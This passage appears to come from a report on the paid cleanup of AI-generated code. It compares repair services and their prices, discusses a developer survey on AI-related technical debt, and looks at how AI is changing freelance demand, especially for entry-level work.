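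Cleanup also seems to be a tiny part of freelance work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article about falling freelance income, cites the data firm Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million projects posted on Upwork in 2025. Freelancer.com's 10,760 listings would be about 0.5% of that. This is only a rough comparison because the platforms differ, but code repairs must be an even smaller share.

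Other reports describe rising demand for AI-related work in general. Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* reports that demand grew 109% for skills with "AI" in their names and 23% for the rest. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. These categories include building AI tools and using them in video and design, so the growth could have happened without any increase in code cleanup. Both companies also benefit when clients believe that AI creates work.

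Short-term changes are especially unreliable. StaffingHub's *Hiring in quality project management up as companies address AI quality gaps* reports that quality assurance work on Upwork rose 9% and translation work 29% in one month, and attributes this mainly to companies adding human checks to AI output. By contrast, Vollna's annual count showed a 20% fall in translation projects.

### What clients think a repair is worth

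Freelancers told the Guardian that clients budget for a quick repair when the job can take as long as starting again. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down an offer of about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes, which would work out at more than $130 an hour, twice Van Linda's rate of $65. But Nathan McConnell, a multimedia editor, spent two to three hours on each card in an AI-generated tarot deck. If 15 illustrations took two hours each, $500 would pay less than $17 an hour.

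The freelancers in these examples repair pictures, and software owners may be worse than those freelancers' clients at estimating the work. Anyone can see an extra finger on a tarot card, but the owner of a vibe-coded shop sees a working checkout page and can't tell that four separate functions calculate the delivery charge. The shop also cost very little to build, which probably makes any repair bill look large.

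### Prices and what they buy

The cheapest sellers offer small repairs at fixed prices. Igor's slopfix, which shares its name with the $10,000 team, sets its quote by the project's size and technology, and agrees with each client beforehand what "fixed" will mean. Ghostpilotdev's Fiverr listing, *I will fix any bug in your vibe coded app*, offers to fix up to three issues for a flat fee and lists "cleanup of messy AI-generated code" as one possible issue. Human Loop charges by the issue. ProofForge Rescue's *48-hour repair sprints* and GetDevDone's *Order the service your project needs* sell packages with time limits, while Valletta Software's *Vibe Coding Cleanup* begins with a paid audit.

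| Seller | Price | What the client gets |
|---|---:|---|
| slopfix (Igor's business) | usually $30–100 | A repair, or a full refund |
| Human Loop | from $50–100 | Each extra small fault, after a first quick fix |
| ghostpilotdev | $120 | Up to three issues |
| ProofForge Rescue | $149 | One to three fixes in 48 hours, where feasible |
| Valletta Software | from $199 | An audit of eight areas, with any cleanup priced separately |
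| ProofForge Rescue | $299–499 | Deeper bug fixing, basic interface work and notes |
| GetDevDone | $499 | Up to one day on critical faults |
| ProofForge Rescue | $500–1,500 a month | A weekly queue of repairs |
| Slopfix | up to $10,000 | Three engineers for a week, paid by how much of the target they remove |

Slopfix looks expensive beside the other sellers mainly because it sells much more labour. Its three engineers each work five days, at about $667 per engineer per day, which is a third more than GetDevDone charges for up to a day. A repair price of $30 to $100 would buy 22 to 72 minutes at Slopfix's full rate of about $83 an hour. The cheapest sellers presumably rely heavily on agents or have low living costs, and they can't spend long learning what an unfamiliar program does.

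Slopfix is the only seller in the table that promises a smaller codebase. Valletta Software ranks problems by which will hurt the owner first. Bhushan follows a similar order in seven-day, fixed-price "Rescue Sprints", fixing security holes first, then memory leaks, oversized components and duplication. These sellers talk to customers all the time, so their offers are some evidence of what customers want, which seems to be an application that works. Slopfix may have found a need that the others overlook, or it may be charging for something that most owners would put last.

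More thorough services rarely publish prices. Litslink (2026), which sells software development, describes a typical cleanup as an audit followed by refactoring, automated tests, CI checks and documentation. Some firms do this in fixed-price sprints, and others place senior developers in the client's team by the month. Kosmoweb's *Vibe Code Rescue* says that rebuilding is faster and cheaper than refactoring in about 15% of cases, and offers to rebuild in six to ten weeks. The firm sells both services, so it has a financial interest in that estimate.

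A monthly retainer may suit an owner whose agents add features every week. At $1,500 a month, ProofForge Rescue's would cost $18,000 a year, nearly twice the price of one Slopfix week, but someone would keep looking at the code throughout the year. An owner with only one broken page doesn't need a retainer or a Slopfix week.

### Developers who clean up on salary

Many people who repair AI-written code do so as part of a salaried job, so they never appear in marketplace data. The most detailed survey of them is Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, all of whom had used AI at work in the past year. Sonar sells SonarQube, the code-scanning tool used in the experiment on clean and messy code, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code.

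Respondents spent an average of 24% of their working week on "toil", described in the survey as tasks that hinder productivity or cause frustration, such as managing technical debt and debugging poorly documented code. Besker and others found that developers lose a similar share, 23%, to technical debt alone. If a developer costs €150,000 a year, as Software Improvement Group assumes, toil costs the employer about €36,000 of that. Only part of this toil comes from AI-written code, but even a third of the amount, €12,000, would exceed Slopfix's fee for one developer.

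Frequent and occasional AI users spent almost the same share of their time on toil, although 75% of respondents agreed that AI reduces it. Perhaps people with the most tedious work use AI most often, or AI saves time on some tasks and creates others. Sonar's figures give some support to the second explanation. Among those who used AI several times a day, 25% named correcting or rewriting AI-generated code as one of their biggest sources of toil, compared with 15% of weekly or occasional users. Frequent users complained less about finding information and understanding existing systems.

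In the survey result most relevant to Slopfix's business, 40% of respondents said AI had added to technical debt by creating unnecessary or duplicative code, and 27% said it had created code that was hard to maintain or refactor. Respondents were asked in which ways, if any, AI had affected their team's technical debt, and could choose several answers from a list. Someone who had seen only two unnecessary functions in a year could truthfully choose the answer about duplicative code. With this format, 88% reported at least one harm and 93% at least one benefit, so companies selling either cleanup or coding agents could quote the survey accurately.

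Small changes in wording also affect the survey's results. When asked about effects on technical debt, 32% of respondents said AI had improved maintainability, but 56% reported a positive effect on maintainability when asked to rate AI's impact on a list of outcomes. Sonar's headline that 96% of developers "don't fully trust" AI-generated code to be functionally correct has a similar problem, because it counts everyone who chose anything short of "completely agree".

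Reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's for 38% of survey respondents and less for 27%. 72% said their teams used AI to refactor or optimise existing code, but only 43% of those who used it for this rated it very or extremely effective, one of the lowest scores for any task. That low rating counts against Slopfix, which relies on agents to refactor code, though the answers are more than a year old and describe weaker models than Slopfix can use now.

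### Is this like cleaning up after outsourcing?

Tom's Hardware described Slopfix as a successor to businesses that fixed outsourced code and, later, cloud migrations. The evidence for this comparison is mostly programmers' recollections. It is appealing because outsourcing, cloud migration and AI each let companies get software more cheaply and left specialists to fix the resulting problems.

A Slashdot commenter who had freelanced as a programmer in the early 2000s recalled repairing Excel and Access systems that were beyond the competence of the small business owners who had built them. The commenter wrote that these clients were usually cheap and could make absurd requests, such as a $500 replacement for eBay with built-in voice calling. Illustrators now say similar things about clients with AI-generated pictures. Another commenter had worked on similar projects where professionals were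 still struggling with the amateurs' original design years later, and concluded that starting again was almost always better. If that is typical, spending a week deleting code may leave the most expensive problem, the original design, in place.

The clients in these stories built the software themselves, so they are closer to today's vibe coders than to companies that hired an offshore contractor. Another commenter joked that people laid off by India's outsourcing firms might be moving into vibe-code cleanup. Bhushan does work from India, keeping US hours for clients that are mostly American start-ups. According to Freelance Informer, Harsh Kumar, an India-based developer who spoke to NBC News, reports growing demand for repairs. Two people aren't evidence of a general shift, but cleanup can be done remotely just as the original programming could, so the same wage differences should affect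 who gets the work.

Paid cleanup of AI-generated code could be a shorter-lived business than cleanup of outsourced code. When a better coding agent comes out, the owner of a messy codebase can use it on the old code the same day, whereas better outsourcing contractors didn't automatically repair what worse ones had left behind.

### New work, lost work and who gets it

Al-Sibai's *Desperate Companies Now Hiring Humans to Fix What AI Botched* describes companies that replaced workers with AI and now hire freelancers to repair the results. In this account, cleanup restores some of the work that AI took away. Sellers of code repairs, by contrast, report that their clients are mostly founders, salespeople and small businesses, many of whom might never have hired a developer. Repairing their code is new work because, as one Slashdot commenter argued, such people used to give up with nothing to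 show for it, but now get a large amount of bad code into use.

Cleanup listings can increase whether developers' total income rises or falls. Suppose a business would once have paid a developer $5,000 for an application, but now builds it with AI and pays $500 for repairs. That adds one cleanup listing but reduces developers' income by $4,500. If the business would never have commissioned the application, the same listing increases their income by $500.

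Studies of the wider freelance market suggest that the losses are larger so far. Research in *Management Science*, cited by Search Engine Journal, found that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation had fallen 21% relative to less exposed ones. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a later paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, covering 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Vollna's count of new projects fell more steeply in 2025, by 27% in IT and networking, but such a count can also fall because clients move to other platforms or post fewer jobs in a weak economy.

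Siddiq and Zhang also found that in the exposed categories, a freelancer's education, work history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This may matter more to people who clean up code than the other finding does. The study covers freelance work in general, but an owner who can't read code will struggle to recognise a careful engineer, since a careless repair can look finished for months, and may well choose the cheapest.

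Beginners seem to be losing the most. Huxiu reports that entry-level projects fell from nearly 15% of Upwork's total in 2024 to under 9% in 2025, and that their number dropped 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Almost half of the AI-related projects in IT and networking ask for expert experience. Cleanup is unlikely to give beginners another way in, because the hard part is judging which code is safe to remove. One Slashdot commenter described repairing AI-generated code from juniors who cost about half as much as an entry-level engineer. Another replied that in ten years those juniors would be middle-aged vibe coders, whereas entry-level engineers would have become senior ones, and that nobody would be left to fix the code.

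AI agents may soon take over the cheapest cleanup jobs. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu. Every one-off job in the table above has a starting price below $500, except Slopfix's week. An owner can already ask an agent to fix a broken login page before paying somebody $100 to do it. The remaining customers may be people whose agents couldn't fix the problem.

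Software companies are automating the larger jobs as well. Sonar (2026) has launched an agent that fixes code issues and scans each fix before it ships. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first part of 2026. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which sells Codex, and the figure includes tasks the agent failed to complete. Still, more people are willing to give an agent a day's work, and merging one group of duplicate functions usually takes less time than that.

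The freelancers in the Guardian's report disagree about how long their work will last. A writer expects five to ten years, while a graphic designer expects AI to match her within a year or two. Nobody in Search Engine Journal's summary makes a forecast for code. Huxiu's data suggest that sellers may do better by taking responsibility for a result than by selling hours of repair. On Upwork, income from basic AI tasks fell 28% in a year, while the volume of services in which experienced people use AI to do more grew 72%. Slopfix's inventory and warranty put it partly in the second group. However, one of Huxiu's examples, a marketing consultant who doubled the number of clients with AI's help, was also able to charge 20% more an hour.
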